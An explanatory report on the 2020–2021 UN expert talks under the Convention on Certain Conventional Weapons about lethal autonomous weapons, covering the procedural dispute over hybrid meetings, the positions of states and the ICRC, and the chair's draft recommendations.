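# The UN expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2020 and 2021

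## The mandate, the pandemic and the dispute over hybrid meetings

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Diplomats usually call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In 2019 the states in these talks gave themselves two years to agree on recommendations for governing them. They lost most of the first year to the pandemic and a dispute over whether a meeting held partly by video was a proper meeting.

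States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or that strike civilians indiscriminately, and it entered into force in 1983. As Davis explains in *Global and regional instruments for conventional arms control*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the CCW is only an umbrella treaty. The rules on particular weapons are in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join. The parties can add new ones, as they did for lasers in 1995 and for explosive remnants in 2003, and a CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would normally be another protocol. The laser protocol is the obvious precedent because, according to the UN Office for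 Disarmament Affairs in *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2021), it was the first ban on a weapon not yet used on the battlefield.

The CCW had 125 parties at the end of 2020. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal by objecting, however many others support it. A party that dislikes a proposal can also let it pass by staying silent. Davis attributes the lack of progress at recent CCW meetings to the absence of consensus, and writes that a handful of states have obstructed most of the agenda. States can avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the convention. When the CCW's amended protocol on mines fell short of a ban, a parallel process produced the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. By 2020 campaigners were already recommending the same route for autonomous weapons if the CCW failed.

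### The Group, the guiding principles and the 2019 mandate

Experts held three informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference (the parties hold one every five years) set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. The Group is open to every state party and, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, to non-party states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning these weapons. This allowed it to discuss and advise, but to draft a treaty it would have needed a negotiating mandate, which the parties could grant only by consensus.

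The Group's main product by 2019 was a set of 11 non-binding guiding principles. Bruun, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, another chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, highlights three ideas. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons. Humans, not machines, remain responsible for their use. The interaction between human and machine should ensure that the weapons are used in compliance with international law, a principle the Group added in 2019 to those it had affirmed the year before. Other principles call for legal checks on new weapons, risk assessment during design and testing, and safeguards against hacking and theft by terrorists. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, objects that the principles mostly restate existing law and contain no clear plan for putting it into practice. That description seems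 fair, though it also explains how the Group, which decides by consensus, was able to agree on all 11.

In November 2019 the annual meeting of the parties extended the Group's work through 2020 and 2021. The Group was to use the principles as a basis for consensus recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework" for these weapons, in time for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. "Framework" was deliberately open and could mean a treaty, a political declaration, or a compilation of existing law. States that disagreed about the goal could therefore agree on a programme and leave the choice between those outcomes for later. Acheson (2021), in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, an editorial for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, calls the deal "rather strained" and recalls that it disappointed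 most activists and many diplomats.

### Written work in place of the first sessions

The Group was to meet in Geneva on 22–26 June and 10–14 August 2020, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Neither session took place. The chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, had already moved some of the work into writing on 24 March, when he invited the parties to explain how they understood the guiding principles and applied them nationally.

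The two published counts of the replies cover different sets of papers. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states parties, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society organisations. Human Rights Watch's figure of 30 covers the submissions that the Group's next chair drew on for his summary, all made before the September meeting. The accompanying list has 28 papers from single states, one on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement and one by nine states jointly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contributed a further paper, and campaigners' papers are not on the list. Late papers may explain part of the gap. The deadline was 1 August, but in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* the Israeli and Italian commentaries are dated 31 August and the American one 1 September.

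Kārkliņš condensed the replies into a "commonalities paper", dated 15 September 2020. He found six recurring points of agreement:

- International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and regulates their use.
- The guiding principles hold for the whole life cycle of a weapon.
- States need to do more work on the type and extent of human involvement or control that the law requires.
- Each state needs national measures to ensure that its forces can use such weapons lawfully.
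- Weapon reviews, the legal checks that states make of new weapons, must pay particular attention to the unusual characteristics of this technology.
- The CCW remains the appropriate place for the work.

Most of these points were uncontroversial. The first was already a guiding principle, and the third was an agreement that a question was still open. The replies also differed on the purpose of the principles. Bruun reports that Finland and France thought them ready for states to apply at national level, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted further work. The paper was a chair's working paper in which Kārkliņš gave his own reading of other people's submissions, and no state had to accept it.

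### The quarrel over format

By then, states also disagreed over whether the Group could meet at all. Most, including France and the United States, stressed the need for flexibility and favoured online or hybrid meetings, with some delegates in the room and others on a screen. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela criticised the idea. They said that delegations do not all have the same technology and that a convenient hour in Geneva falls at night elsewhere. Russia went further than the others and argued for postponing everything until delegates could meet in person. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020), reported that Russia had suggested waiting until 2021.

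The hybrid session went ahead anyway. Bruun writes that the Group "eventually agreed" to the format, but according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the meeting took place over one party's objection. The Office does not name the party, but the position is recognisably Russia's. The party argued that there was no consensus on how to hold the meeting, and that the subject required experts from capitals to attend in person. The first argument is harder to answer, because if the format of a meeting is itself a decision, a single objection should have been enough to block it under the CCW's consensus rule.

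Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela took part in September despite their reservations. Russia stayed away and afterwards insisted that the meeting had "no official status". It set out this view in a paper of 13 April 2021, *The Position on the Status of the Meetings in 2020*, which Human Rights Watch cites.

The charge that Russia was stalling is credible but unproven. Formalities largely displaced substance in 2020, and Bruun suggests that some states, "Russia in particular", may have wilfully exploited the situation to halt the process. Russia had a plausible motive, since Acheson counts it among the militarised countries that want as few limits on these weapons as possible, and such a state loses nothing by delay. But the same UN yearbook records that one party also objected to two other CCW expert meetings the following week, on explosive remnants of war and on improvised explosive devices.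 If that was Russia again, as seems likely, it was not objecting to the autonomous weapons talks alone. Russia had also submitted a national commentary that summer, which would be odd if it only wanted to stop the work.

### The September 2020 session

The Group met from 21 to 25 September 2020 at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. Distancing rules limited each delegation to one person in the room. Others joined online, a first for the CCW, and UN Web TV broadcast the proceedings. The chair was now Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had also chaired the 2019 talks. Kārkliņš returned on the third day, as former chair, to present his paper. In its opening statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States thanked Kārkliņš for the paper and said the Group was starting with "a substantial body of work to consider".

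Representatives of 56 states attended, compared with an average of 90 at the eight earlier meetings. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Diplomatic talks re-convene* (2020), thought the low turnout was most likely due to short notice, since registration had opened only days before. According to its list of participants, one of the 56, Egypt, had signed the convention but not become a party, so 55 of the 125 parties attended, fewer than half. Some other accounts get this slightly wrong.

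The first morning began with an informal exchange on procedure. Reaching Critical Will lists the agenda as "adopted", whereas the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs refers to a draft agenda and a provisional programme of work. The agenda had six items: the challenges these weapons pose to humanitarian law, how to characterise them, the human element in the use of force, military applications, policy options, and possible consensus recommendations.

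The session made more progress on substance than its circumstances had suggested it would. States did not agree on a definition or on whether they needed one, and the Netherlands remarked that the Group had made the least progress on this question. But according to Bruun, their views converged on treating autonomy as a spectrum, letting human control guide any definition, and keeping a definition technology-neutral so that it would not become outdated. Germany and Ireland argued that "lethal" should not be a defining feature, because lethality depends on how people use a system. Austria, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States agreed. States also accepted that human control is a means of complying with the law, depends heavily on context, and extends across a weapon's life cycle. Human Rights Watch counted 46 states that spoke, of which at least 30 used the phrase "human control" and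 at least 16 of those "meaningful human control". Support for the phrase was wider than agreement on its meaning, and states remained divided over whether to negotiate a treaty.

Chile listed what it saw as the core commonalities, including the need for legally binding rules. Not every state accepted the list, though most welcomed the attempt. Bruun cautions that, because Russia was absent, nobody can assume it shared any of the common ground found that week. Since the body works by consensus, agreement among the states present means less than it seems to. The session made no decisions. Gjorgjinski proposed three work streams, on law, technology and military matters, but they did not start that year.

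### November 2020 to April 2021

A second hybrid session was due on 2–6 November. A draft programme of work for it is dated 27 October, but the Group then postponed the session until delegates could again meet in person in Geneva. It never took place as a session of the 2020 Group.

The loss of the CCW's annual meeting, due on 11–13 November, did more lasting damage, because the parties use that meeting to settle the next year's dates, chairs and budgets. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs attributes the failure to hold it to pandemic restrictions on meeting in person. Human Rights Watch adds that the disagreement over the status of the September session contributed to a last-minute postponement. The Group entered 2021 without agreed meeting dates. The meeting's president-designate, Robbert Jan Gabriëlse of the Netherlands, consulted the parties on passing a minimum of decisions by silence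 procedure, under which a text is adopted unless somebody objects before a deadline. The parties did not agree on the arrangements for 2021 until 14 April, after what the United Nations yearbook for that year calls "lengthy procedural debates". They agreed in writing, the day after the date on Russia's paper. Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium became the new chair.

Gjorgjinski issued his Chairperson's summary of the 2020 discussions on 19 April 2021, as a working paper on his own authority. He had proposed it on 30 November 2020, when it was clear that the Group would produce no agreed report, and had asked the parties for written contributions. The summary covers only 2020, although *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (Digital Watch, 2021) presented it as the close of the 2020–2021 Group's work. Pecsteen wrote a separate summary at the end of 2021.

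In the April text, Gjorgjinski went further than Kārkliņš had. He described the debate and also proposed elements on which states might build consensus recommendations. Under these elements, humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines, and commanders and operators must apply it through a responsible chain of command. Using a weapon is unlawful if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. States must ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the system and its use. Another element protects civilian and military research from interference. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, Gjorgjinski also recorded an "emerging consensus" that fully autonomous weapons beyond human control could not be used in accordance with humanitarian law, a bold claim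 given that one major military power had boycotted that week's talks.

On what to do next, he listed four options:

1. A legally binding instrument, with prohibitions, regulations, positive obligations or some combination of them. One proposal attached to this option was a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime.
2. A political declaration of important principles, such as human control.
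3. A non-binding technical document that compiles existing law and good practice.
4. No further legal measures, on the view that existing law is clear and sufficient.

He noted that the options need not exclude one another. Digital Watch's history of the talks shows that the Group had included much the same four options on the central question three years earlier, in its 2018 report.

### The return to Geneva

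Three CCW meetings that the new calendar had set for July 2021 also moved to August because of continuing restrictions on travel and in-person meetings. Acheson instead attributes the lack of a formal session of the Group in early summer to Russia's refusal to accept any meeting that was not fully in person. The two explanations are compatible, since Russia's objection ruled out hybrid or online sessions while the pandemic prevented fully in-person ones.

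Pecsteen therefore held an informal online exchange, for a few hours a day from 28 June, on the written proposals states had sent him. Reaching Critical Will's *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists the exchange as running until 5 July, but Acheson, writing for the same organisation on 13 July, says it ended on 2 July. Acheson's date is more reliable because the earlier listing shows only what was planned.

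| Dates | Format | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22–26 June 2020 | Planned for Geneva | Not held |
| 10–14 August 2020 | Planned for Geneva | Not held |
| 21–25 September 2020 | Hybrid | Held without Russia; no decisions |
| 2–6 November 2020 | Planned as hybrid | Not held |
| 28 June–2 July 2021 | Online | Informal exchange |
| 3–13 August 2021 | In person | First formal session of 2021 |
| 24 September–1 October 2021 | In person | Second formal session |
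| 2–8 December 2021 | In person | Third formal session |

The three formal sessions in 2021 added up to 20 working days, which, according to Human Rights Watch, was what states had originally set aside for 2020 and 2021 together. The Group thus got its full allowance in 2021, with nothing deducted for the week in September 2020. This was consistent with Russia's view of that week, though it may simply have been the easiest way to make up lost time. It also meant that the last session would end on 8 December, five days before the Review Conference opened.

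## What treaty supporters, their opponents and the states in between wanted

On 26 April 2021 Pecsteen wrote to the Group to invite proposals for its recommendations. The replies and the statements of September 2020 show what each government wanted. States disagreed mainly over whether existing international law is adequate for weapons that select their own targets. Most of those that took a position said it was not and wanted a treaty, but the United States and Russia were among those that disagreed. The two sides also often had different weapons in mind, so some of their disagreements and agreements are smaller than they look.

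### States that wanted a treaty

The largest bloc supporting a treaty was the Non-Aligned Movement, which called for a binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations. It based its case on ethics and on three principles of humanitarian law: distinction between civilians and combatants, proportionality (no excessive civilian harm) and precaution in attack. The Arab Group also wanted a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), it raised security concerns as well, arguing that these weapons would probably spread and reach armed groups.

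The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 65 parties behind group statements of this kind, just over half of the CCW's 125. Human Rights Watch seems to rely on those statements when it claims that a majority of the parties favour a treaty. It found at least 20 individual states that had argued for new law around the September 2021 session. A bloc's statement is weak evidence of what each member wants. India, for example, belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but opposed a treaty.

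A smaller, cross-regional group made more specific demands. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay formed it in 2021 as the Group of Six, and Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine had joined by September. These ten states asked for a new CCW protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that target people, and any that people cannot sufficiently predict, oversee or explain. They argued that soldiers recognise surrender by reading body language and cultural nuance, which biometric markers do not capture. They also expected programmers to pass their own biases on to the weapons. Nigeria, Guatemala and Kazakhstan brought the group to 13 by the end of the year, and in 2022 eleven of them tabled a full treaty text, the *Draft Protocol VI* (2022).

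Brazil, Chile and Mexico usually spoke together, and they proposed their own elements for a treaty. These would ban systems that make life-and-death decisions, lack human control, leave nobody responsible, or are too complex for a person to understand. The three states also pointed out that the existing rules do not include the concept of meaningful human control, although many governments say that humans must keep such control over these weapons.

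The same three states signed a joint paper with Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. It followed a 2020 joint commentary by nine states, which included these seven as well as Belgium, whose ambassador now chaired the Group, and Germany, which was now writing with France. The seven argued that states should ask whether they can use a weapon lawfully, and then whether they should use it at all. The paper calls for limits on autonomy and for "positive and negative obligations", wording broad enough for governments that had not committed themselves to a treaty. Bruun's chapter on 2021, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, lists five of the seven as treaty supporters. Ireland and Luxembourg are not on the list, though she does not present it as complete.

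Sri Lanka put the ethical objection most plainly in September 2020, when it asked if it is appropriate, however precise the weapon, to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies. Better accuracy cannot answer that objection, which is one reason the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments.

### The Red Cross position of May 2021

The ICRC had called for international limits since 2015 without saying whether they should be binding. On 12 May 2021 it recommended a treaty. This mattered because the organisation has long helped prepare new humanitarian law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to follow its position.

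As the ICRC (2021) defines it, an autonomous weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. This covers weapons that armed forces already have, such as the guns that defend warships against missiles. The ICRC did not want to ban all of them. It recommended three things:

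1. A ban on unpredictable systems, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. A ban on systems designed or used to apply force against people.
3. Binding limits on all the others. These would restrict the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use (for example, to places without civilians). They would also require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

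The ICRC's case for the first ban is mostly legal. Humanitarian law already requires commanders to limit the effects of a strike, which they cannot do if they cannot anticipate what will trigger it. Machine learning makes this harder because people struggle to understand how such software reaches its results, and a system that keeps learning in the field may change its targeting after lawyers have approved it. By the ICRC's reasoning, many of these weapons are already unlawful, and a treaty would mainly clarify which ones.

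The ban on targeting people goes further. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on conduct and can change in seconds. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC doubts that anyone can reduce this to a target profile. It does not call every such weapon illegal, but finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which one would not create a significant risk of violations. Its case for a ban therefore rests partly on ethics. A human soldier may hold fire even when the law permits a shot, and the ICRC argues that killing by profile removes that possibility. It also thought existing practice was little obstacle to a ban, because it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except anti-personnel mines, which most states have already banned.

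The limits in the third recommendation largely reflect how armed forces already use autonomous weapons, which is mostly for short periods, against objects such as missiles and radars, away from civilians and under supervision. A truck, unlike a warship, may stop being a military target during an attack, for example if it was carrying troops when the weapon was launched but is carrying vegetables when it strikes. The ICRC feared that, without binding rules, armed forces would start to use these weapons for longer, over wider areas and in cities.

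Supporters of the weapons often reply that machines could follow the law better than humans do. The ICRC answers, persuasively, that humans are responsible for applying the law in both cases, so the comparison should be between people who choose the specific targets they attack and people who don't. Its further claim that autonomy weakens precision and accuracy is less convincing, because it is based on how the weapons work and not on test results. An autonomous defensive gun with seconds to stop a rocket may well do better than a gunner. But the argument does establish that the user of an autonomous weapon knows less about what it will hit.

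### The campaigners' case that the law has gaps

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had grown from 113 organisations to 165 in a year, according to its *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020). Its proposed treaty resembled the ICRC's scheme but added a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch, which helped to draft the proposal, explains that an obligation about conduct will not go out of date as quickly as a rule about particular machines. The obligation would cover police forces as well as armies.

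In a briefing paper for the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) argues that existing law falls short because the drafters of the Geneva Conventions took for granted that humans would decide when to use force, and so wrote no rule requiring it. States therefore have to rely on the Martens Clause, which applies to situations that no treaty covers and refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch believes that autonomous weapons violate both, but governments can easily disagree about standards so vague. The organisation points out that in the 1990s states also disagreed over whether existing law prohibited blinding lasers, but adopted a ban because it would make the law clear.

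It also argues that the disagreement over whether existing law is adequate is itself a reason to clarify the law with a treaty. In *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), the United States concluded instead from this disagreement that states should first work out what existing law requires, and might then find that they disagreed less about the need for new rules.

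### What China would have banned

In September 2020 China suggested a treaty modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. This looked like a breakthrough, since it put a major military power on the side of a binding instrument. The definition that China had proposed in 2018 makes the offer much smaller. As *China's position on autonomous weapons* sets out, a weapon needs five features to count:

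- It carries a large enough charge to kill.
- It operates without human intervention or control during its entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its own functions.

China used the same five features in a 2022 paper, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that they are cumulative, so a weapon that lacks any one of them stays outside the ban. A weapon with an off switch would therefore not be banned. Almost all the autonomous weapons that the ICRC found in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, and a weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal. China could therefore support this ban without giving up anything its armed forces were likely to want. It also did not press its case, and Human Rights Watch found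 that in the autumn of 2021 China took no clear position on whether existing law was adequate.

### The United States and its code of conduct

In *Possible options for addressing the humanitarian and international security challenges* (2020), the United States argued that seizing the opportunities of the technology can matter as much as reducing its risks. It said that more accurate weapons could spare civilians and that autonomy could keep soldiers out of danger. The United States considered existing law "robust and coherent" and was not persuaded that a treaty was necessary. It also worried that states would write down conclusions that technology would soon make obsolete. Its slogan was "form must follow function", meaning that the Group should settle the substance before deciding what kind of document to produce.

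The United States proposed looking at three uses of autonomy: helping a weapon more accurately strike a target that a person has picked, using software to inform human decisions, and letting a weapon select and engage targets that its operator did not specifically intend when activating it. Only the last involves an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. The first offers the clearest humanitarian benefit, and the ICRC did not want to restrict it. The United States and the ICRC therefore disagreed less than their stated positions suggested, though the American position left room for autonomous weapons that attack people.

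For weapons that select targets themselves, the United States listed precautions such as warnings to ships and aircraft, monitoring, and torpedoes that sink if they miss. It also wanted the Group to compile good practices in testing, training and legal review. In 2021, Bruun reports, the United States worked hard to promote a non-binding code of conduct. This fitted poorly with its slogan, because a code of conduct is also a form and states had not agreed on the substance. The best defence is that governments can revise a code much more easily than a treaty, so they lose less by choosing it early, though treaty supporters object that governments can also ignore a code more easily.

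### Russia and the other opponents

Russia wanted less than the United States did. Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) maintains that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and does not need modernising. Russia opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. It also thought it too early to discuss negotiating "rules of conduct", which seems to exclude the American code too.

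Russia opposed a ban partly on humanitarian grounds. It argued that autonomy could reduce accidental attacks on civilians, since human operators make mistakes because of their mental or physical state. It feared that hasty rules would hold back peaceful robotics, and it pointed out that public attitudes to a technology can change with experience. It also rejected dividing weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to some states' political preferences. In response to the argument from the Martens Clause, it said that humanity and public conscience alone are not sufficient grounds for a ban.

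In its paper, Russia also accepted that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area of use could make it more predictable and help keep its use lawful. Most of the ICRC's proposed regulations are limits of this kind. But Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

Russia would support at most a non-binding manual or compendium of existing law. The idea of a compendium came from Portugal, which had in mind the Montreux Document, a similar restatement of the law on private military companies. Portugal said its proposal did not rule out a later treaty, but several opponents of a treaty took it up as a way forward. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the proposal a "distraction".

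Australia, India, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom also warned against premature regulation. According to Bruun, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom thought it would be enough to clarify existing law and add some positive obligations (things states must do). That is closer to the American position than to the Russian one. Japan stressed that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement and that delegating some tasks to machines could improve compliance. Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom also joined Canada and the United States in a paper that took up four elements for further work from Chile, a treaty supporter. India was more resistant, holding that existing law is sufficient and objecting to international prescriptions even for weapon reviews, which it regarded as a national matter.

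### The French–German outline

France and Germany looked for a position between these camps. Under their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), states would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human chain of command and control". Other lethal weapons with autonomous features would remain permissible, but humans would have to understand how the system works, set its mission and its limits in time and space, and take the critical decisions on the use of force. States would implement much of this through national measures, and a committee of technical experts within the CCW would monitor the technology. The outline does not require any of this to be in a treaty.

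France distinguished "fully" from "partially" autonomous lethal weapons in its own paper, *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021). A fully autonomous weapon acts without any human supervision, and sets its own objectives or changes its mission without human approval. France would renounce such weapons because there could be no lasting assurance that they would comply with the law. A partially autonomous weapon can identify and engage targets by itself, but within a framework that a commander has set. France wanted to keep these for their military benefits and thought they could also reduce collateral damage.

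Pecsteen adopted the distinction in his first drafts, and both sides criticised it. Several delegations doubted that anyone could write workable rules based on levels of autonomy. Austria, Ireland and Palestine preferred to regulate how states use the weapons, as did the United States. For treaty supporters, the distinction also put some weapons in the wrong category. A weapon that searches for human targets within limits set by a commander would be only "partially" autonomous, so the French–German scheme would regulate what the ICRC and the Group of Ten wanted to ban. The fully autonomous category covers weapons that choose their own war aims, which few commanders would want. Russia rejected any special category for existing systems with a high degree of autonomy.

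### How two tiers attracted both sides

The distinction between "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons was poorly received, but the two-tier approach behind it drew more support. Under this approach, states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It was not specific to France and Germany. Article 36, a British disarmament group, had outlined a similar structure for a treaty in *Building towards a common solution* (2020), and the ICRC, the Group of Ten and the campaigners all structured their proposals this way. Bruun describes growing support for the approach during 2021.

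Part of the attraction of the two tiers was that they left the legal form open. A treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct can each contain prohibitions and regulations, so governments could choose between them later, as they could under the 2019 mandate. The European Union, whose members included Austria on one side of the treaty question and France on the other, also left the choice open in its joint contribution. The six areas of work it proposed, ranging from humanitarian law to military applications, do not include the choice between a treaty and a declaration (EU, 2021).

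The structure also let states put very little in the upper tier. Bruun saw consensus emerging that states should regulate autonomous weapons according to use and prohibit those that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Opponents of new law could easily accept that prohibition, because it forbids nothing that existing law permits. Treaty supporters wanted the upper tier to include weapons that target people or that lack meaningful human control, but the Group did not agree on those.

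## The points of dispute in the 2021 chair's papers

Pecsteen tried to combine these positions in a single text. On 6 August 2021, halfway through the first formal session, he circulated draft elements for the Group's recommendations, and delegates spent the second week on them. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists a 9 August version, a 20 September revision for the autumn session, and a 29 September addendum on ethics. The Group adopted none of these texts. But governments now had to object to particular wording, and their objections are more informative than their general statements.

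### What Pecsteen proposed

The August draft opened with the risks, then characterised the weapons, set out general commitments and turned to international law, according to the part-by-part comments of Sri Lanka (2021). Pecsteen referred to the UN Charter, human rights law and international criminal law as well as humanitarian law. He also covered human–machine interaction, human responsibility, weapon reviews and measures to reduce risk.

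The core of the papers was a two-tier scheme in which states would reject "fully autonomous" weapons and put conditions on "partially autonomous" ones. Pecsteen took this distinction from France and Germany. He did not say whether the result should be a treaty. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, a commentary for the campaign group Article 36, Moyes (2021) still called the draft "a very positive move" because it gave delegations a common structure to argue about.

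Treaty supporters liked the September revision less. Sri Lanka called parts of it a setback because they gave the impression that the weapons were acceptable as long as states followed certain guidelines. It objected especially to paragraph 5, which presented surveillance technology and self-destruct mechanisms as examples of how autonomy could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law. Sri Lanka was right that a self-destruct mechanism does not help a weapon select the right target, though it does limit how long the weapon can keep selecting targets. In a podcast on the revision, Article 36 complained that Pecsteen had written far more about reducing the risks than about the risks themselves.

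### Full autonomy and the word "lethal"

Pecsteen's August draft defined fully autonomous weapons as "systems designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control". Moyes objected that nobody would build such a system. Switching a weapon on arguably brings it within such a framework, so the definition would cover only machines that act before anyone decides to use them. The ban would not affect a weapon whose users cannot understand its behaviour if a commander had ordered its launch. Moyes wanted to ask instead whether users understand the system, whether it works reliably, and whether they can limit its area and duration enough to predict its effects.

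This objection is strong against Pecsteen's wording but weaker against the definition in France's own paper, because that definition also covers weapons that change their mission without human approval, and software that does this is at least conceivable.

Russia wanted the Group to discuss only fully autonomous systems. Combined with Pecsteen's definition, that would have left it with almost nothing to discuss.

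India, Israel and Russia also insisted on limiting the subject to "lethal" weapons. Bruun reports that most delegations wanted to drop the word, partly because a weapon that doesn't kill can still violate humanitarian law, for example by wounding civilians. These delegations included Austria, Bulgaria, Portugal, Switzerland and the ICRC. France would have left "non-lethal" autonomous systems outside the rules. Chile thought states could postpone the definition until they negotiated a treaty. The dispute over "lethal" could be settled with one sentence stating whether the rules depend on what the weapon does by itself or on the harm that results.

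### Human judgement or a lawful result

All delegations accepted that humanitarian law applies, but they disagreed about what the person using the weapon must do to comply. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that compliance requires value judgements that humans cannot delegate to machines. Proportionality is the clearest case, because an attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Human Rights Watch adds that a slight change in the facts at the moment of attack can change whether the attack is proportionate, so programmers cannot make that judgement in advance.

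France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement. In their view, the important question is whether the attack is lawful, and delegating some tasks to machines may make lawful attacks more likely. Russia, unusually, lists the operator's "ethical, religious or moral values" alongside error and mental state as human factors whose harmful effects autonomy could reduce. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, argues that compassion restrains human soldiers and that fully autonomous weapons would remove that restraint.

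France's proposals suggest that the disagreement was smaller than this exchange implies. Under the outline by France and Germany, humans must exercise their judgement about compliance "in the framework and context of an attack". France therefore seems to have wanted human judgement while denying that existing law explicitly requires it.

The harder question is how long a commander's judgement stays valid. A commander who releases a weapon over open sea, where only enemy warships are sailing, can judge in advance that it will hit nothing else. Over a town, such a judgement may be out of date within minutes. Trials could test the claim that autonomy improves compliance by measuring whether a machine misidentifies fewer targets than soldiers do. States would still have to agree on an interpretation or write a rule on whether a commander may legally rely on the machine, because trials could not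 settle that.

### "Human control" and its substitutes

Most delegations wanted the recommendations to require "human control". Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that resisted the term, and the Group did not adopt it. The alternatives were "judgement" and "involvement". The choice matters because a commander who carefully plans a strike, then launches a weapon that nobody can recall, has exercised judgement but arguably given up control.

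Supporters of the term meant different things by it. Human Rights Watch studied the September 2020 meeting and found that most delegations that addressed the point spoke of control over the weapon, while Mexico and Sweden focused on control over the use of force. At least 12 states stressed that people must understand how the system works. Many wanted predictable weapons and the ability to intervene after activation, and France and Finland wanted reliable communication links. Cuba suggested a sliding scale, with stricter rules for more autonomous and more lethal machines.

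Russia accepted "human control" but rejected "meaningful human control", which it considered irrelevant to the law and likely to politicise the discussion. It also argued, correctly, that direct operation is not the only way to control a machine, since a time limit is also a form of control. But Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods, and without a common standard a government could describe almost any arrangement as control.

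States were closer on practical measures than on the term. Article 36 saw fairly broad agreement that users should limit a weapon's duration and area and understand what it will target. The Group did not accept Pecsteen's specific proposals for the use of the weapons, but it agreed to keep looking for good practice. A detailed list of measures would probably have been more useful than the choice of term, because commanders could have acted on it.

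Pecsteen's phrase "human responsibility" caused a similar but smaller dispute. Delegations including Austria and Cuba pointed out that it is not a legal term. Suggested replacements included "individual criminal responsibility", a narrower term that does not cover the responsibility of states.

### Weapons that target people

Pecsteen did not include a ban on targeting people in the August draft, the September revision or the ethics addendum. Support for one was growing but limited. In *Convergence against killer robots*, Acheson (2021) named nine states, all members of the Group of Ten, that wanted to prohibit weapons that use target profiles of human beings. By Human Rights Watch's count, at least 13 states objected in September 2020 to using autonomous weapons against people, though this does not mean they all proposed a ban. Moyes admitted in the podcast that the idea was less well established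 than the rest of the campaign's programme.

The ICRC compares autonomous weapons to landmines, which also strike victims their users have not chosen. The treaties that restrict or ban mines largely do not cover other weapons that work the same way. The comparison is apt in that neither user knows who will be struck. It is weaker on duration, since a mine can lie in the ground for decades while a munition may search for only a few minutes. Even so, a soldier who surrenders during those minutes could still be struck.

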